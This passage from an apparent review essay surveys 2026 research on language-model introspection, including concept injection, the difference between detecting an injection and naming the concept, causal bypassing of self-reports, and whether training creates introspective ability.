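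In another experiment, which didn't ask the model to look for injections, he put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally apologized and said the word was an accident. If he had injected the "bread" pattern while the model read the earlier text, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The visible conversation was the same in each case, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activity.

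The model seems to be checking the word against an intention, but the injection may instead have made the earlier text seem to be about bread, so that "bread" became a sensible reply from anyone. The model could still copy out the text, so it read the words correctly, but it may not have understood them as before. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by attributing the reply to another assistant and asking the model whether that assistant meant it.

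### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lindsey's score combines detecting an injection with naming the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) scored the two separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4 and 54 percent of injections but named at most 14 percent of the concepts correctly. Llama detected between 4 and 32 percent and named at most 13 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

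When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what, and then guess. The wrong answers alone don't establish this, because a model that gets either the whole concept or nothing would also seem to guess at random when it fails, even though its successes depend on the content.

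Three further experiments support their view better. Having the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation helped it name the concept more than it helped it notice the injection. Stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer hardly changed how often it noticed the injection, but at later layers sharply reduced how often it mentioned the right concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came later, after about 43 words for one layer. Correct naming therefore seems to depend largely on the injection pushing the model's words toward the concept as it writes.

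*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same division inside Gemma 3 27B. A group of components normally promotes the answer "no", and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers reset the most important of these to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they also made the model begin its answer with "Yes", the reset reduced how often it named the concept only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

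Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen, after injecting a concept into it, whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its "yes" there was no evidence of self-knowledge. They then concentrated on layers where it seldom answered yes about the other model. Choosing layers this way partly guarantees the result, so their other questions are more informative. At one such setting, Qwen answered yes in 29 percent of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16 percent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for its own injections, so Qwen showed some sensitivity specific to the question about itself, but also a considerable tendency to say yes to strange questions.

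For small models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that stronger injections increased only this general tendency to answer "yes". In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found evidence that the tendency doesn't fully explain detection. If detection were only a push toward "yes" along one direction, reversing an injection should push toward "no". For 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, they subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's, in both orders. The model reported an injection for both orders in 23 percent of the pairs.

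### A warning light or a self-model

A car's warning light can reliably signal an overheating engine without modeling the car. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that detecting injections doesn't require a self-model, since a one-line rule could do it reliably by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. They add that in Lindsey's experiment, "something altered my activity" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials.

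To separate these, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but didn't change its activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The only other available answer was "nothing happened", which didn't fit either, so the researchers also offered a third option, a manipulation of the text. The models still couldn't tell the two manipulations apart. Llama tended to answer "injection" and Qwen tended to answer "nothing".

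Vision-language models can make the same mistake with images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into six such models and asked what they saw, whether they detected an injected thought, and what it was. In 35 percent of trials with a blank gray image, Gemma 3 27B detected and named the concept without claiming to see it. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials. When asked instead for the first word that came to mind, under the same injection, it named the concept only about 3 percent of the time, so the injection alone does not explain the higher rate. No other model clearly detected and named the concept without claiming to see it.

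But Gemma's reports about where the concept came from were fragile. At twice the injection strength, it reported seeing the absent object in 51 percent of trials, up from 23 percent. When the image showed some other object, its success rate fell from 35 to 3 percent. With a differently worded prompt and no injection, it reported injected thoughts for 93 percent of pictures, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

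A self-model has to distinguish the agent's own states from the rest of the world. An anomaly detector that treats a strange prompt and a strange internal state alike doesn't do that, although it carries some information about the agent. The Gemma result with the gray image comes closer, because the model labels a concept as something other than part of the scene. There is little evidence, though, that the label guides anything else. A tester could inject a concept and then let the model either answer a difficult question or hand it to a colleague. If the model represents its own processing as disturbed, it should hand over more questions, and it should hand over fewer if it is told instead that the colleague has received an injection.

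### When the prompt supplies the report

An input that stays the same can't cause a difference between two runs, but it may still determine most of what the model says. Phongsakon Mark Konrad tested this in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, by holding the intervention fixed and changing the examples in the prompt. He first steered three open models toward joy, anger, fear or calm by adding the matching pattern to their activity, and recorded their answers to 20 questions. He then asked each unsteered model what it would say under a named intervention, such as joy. Some prompts contained answers the model had given under a different intervention, such as anger.

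His measure compares the words in a report with those in the two steered answers:

pull = overlap with the wrong emotion's answer − overlap with the named emotion's answer

A positive value means that the report is closer to the wrong emotion.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
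| An answer actually steered to the named emotion | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

In all three models, the examples moved the reports toward the wrong emotion. In Llama, the shift was 14 percent of the distance from zero to a perfect report, and it was smaller in the other two. The shift was close to zero when the model first had to state, correctly, that the examples came from the other intervention. When it had to state, falsely, that they came from the named one, Gemma's and Llama's reports moved toward the examples again.

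If a benchmark includes a few examples of correct reports, the environment is again a possible explanation for the model's correct reports. The model may be describing its own state or continuing the examples, and both give the same score. Konrad shows more generally that for any single intervention, a program that reads only the prompt could produce the same reports as one that reads the internal state. The tester therefore has to vary the intervention and the examples separately and see which one the reports follow.

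The experiment is weaker evidence about concept injection than its title suggests, because the reporting model was unsteered and had no joy or anger pattern to detect. It had to predict how it would behave, as in the self-prediction studies by Binder and colleagues. Without examples, its reports were barely closer to the right answer than to the wrong one (first row), so there was little self-knowledge for the examples to override. A better test would inject joy or anger while the model writes its report, and pair each injection with examples of joy in some trials and anger in others. If the report is based on the model's state, it should match the injected emotion in all four combinations.

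### Controlling an internal state

In the in-context neurofeedback test by Aoki and colleagues, a model repeats one sentence and tries to raise an unexplained score. To succeed, it has to change its own activity instead of reporting it. The design copies experiments in which a person watches a circle on a screen and tries to make it grow. The circle's size depends on a pattern of brain activity, but nobody tells the person which pattern. For the language model, a classifier computes the score from the model's internal activity, for example from how positively the model seems to represent the sentence.

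Ji-An and colleagues had also tested control, but they let models write new sentences, so a model could raise a "morality" score by writing about kindness. Aoki and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the sentence fixed. They also ran sessions that rewarded the opposite pattern and sessions with random scores. On movie-review sentences, the internal measure of positivity rose over the session under all three kinds of scoring. Without the random scores, they could easily have mistaken this drift for control. After they accounted for the drift, only the weak, inconsistent effects mentioned earlier remained.

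Lindsey got a more positive result with an easier task. He told models to think about a topic, such as aquariums, while copying an unrelated sentence. The models' internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though even then it was usually above its normal level. Because the prompt names the target, any reader could tell which pattern should rise. A model can do this by carrying the word over from the instructions, without monitoring its own activity.

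The negative result isn't conclusive either. The models always chose their most likely next word and had to repeat one sentence, so their activity varied mostly because the conversation grew and the scores changed. This gave them few different attempts to compare. A fairer test would let the model think privately in words before each repetition and check whether it discovers which thoughts raise the score.

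### Correct reports that bypass the state

A report can be accurate on every ordinary input and still not depend on the state it describes. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this *causal bypassing* in 2025. For example, suppose a unit in a network is usually active when the text mentions football. A model could correctly report "active" whenever it reads about football, without using the unit. If a researcher switches the unit off without changing the text, the model will still report "active".

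Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, ran this test on small language models they had trained to report quantities such as the activity of one unit at one word. The reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. When the researchers replaced the true value with a random one, reports on units in later layers mostly failed to follow the new value. Reports for some early layers followed it, with correlations as high as 0.86 when the word was close to the question. Everywhere else, the models had learned to estimate the value from something else that normally correlates with it.

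Tang and colleagues then added such replacements to the training, so that a model was right only if it reported the new value. This fixed most of the failures, and the models also became more accurate on unaltered text of unfamiliar kinds, such as Bengali. A model therefore has to report both natural and altered values accurately. One that is accurate only on natural values reports without using the state, while one that is accurate only on altered values may be detecting anomalies, the same doubt that applies to concept injection.

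No one has applied the first test to the trained-in tendencies. Training on risky choices may have changed the model's choices and its self-description separately. To find out, a researcher could locate the internal change that makes the model choose risky gambles and undo it only while the model answers questions about itself. If the model still describes itself as risk-seeking, its description doesn't depend on the disposition.

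### Whether training reveals an ability or creates one

Many models report their states badly until someone trains them to do it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an extreme case. Its researchers induced a "pain" state that changed a model's behavior and that they could still read from the activity where the answer forms. The untrained model barely reported it more often than in matched controls, by 2.2 percentage points at most, but after training it could name the state without error. (The result concerns a pattern of activity and doesn't show that the model felt pain.)

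Such training can't show that the model could already report the state before. A classifier can also learn to read the state, but its success wouldn't show that the model had this ability. Training the model might similarly build a new connection between the state and the answer. It apparently did in the study by Tang and colleagues, where models couldn't report on units or layers that the training had left out. When the researchers switched off the trained additions while the model read the text, its reports no longer followed altered values at all, so the training had to change how the model processed the text as well as how it answered.

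The evidence for a prior ability is better for injected concepts. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector using examples of correct reports about 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't contain information about whether there is an injection or which concept it is. The rest of the network must already carry that information and be able to pass it on. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more willing to report.

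Ordinary training seems both to enable such reports and to suppress them. When the researchers removed the internal direction behind Gemma's refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 11 to 64 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent. But before assistant training, Gemma's base model reported injections about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. None of that training was about injections, so the ability was a by-product.

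Training a model to report on itself can also change what it reports on. Blandfort and Pawar found that models trained to predict their own behavior then behaved differently, so a prediction could match the old behavior but not the new. Researchers must therefore measure the behavior again after training. They should also test reports about a different kind of state. If a model that has practiced reporting the weights behind its choices also gets better at noticing injected concepts, the training has probably strengthened some general access to its own states. If it improves only at reporting weights, it may have learned only a new way to answer one kind of question.
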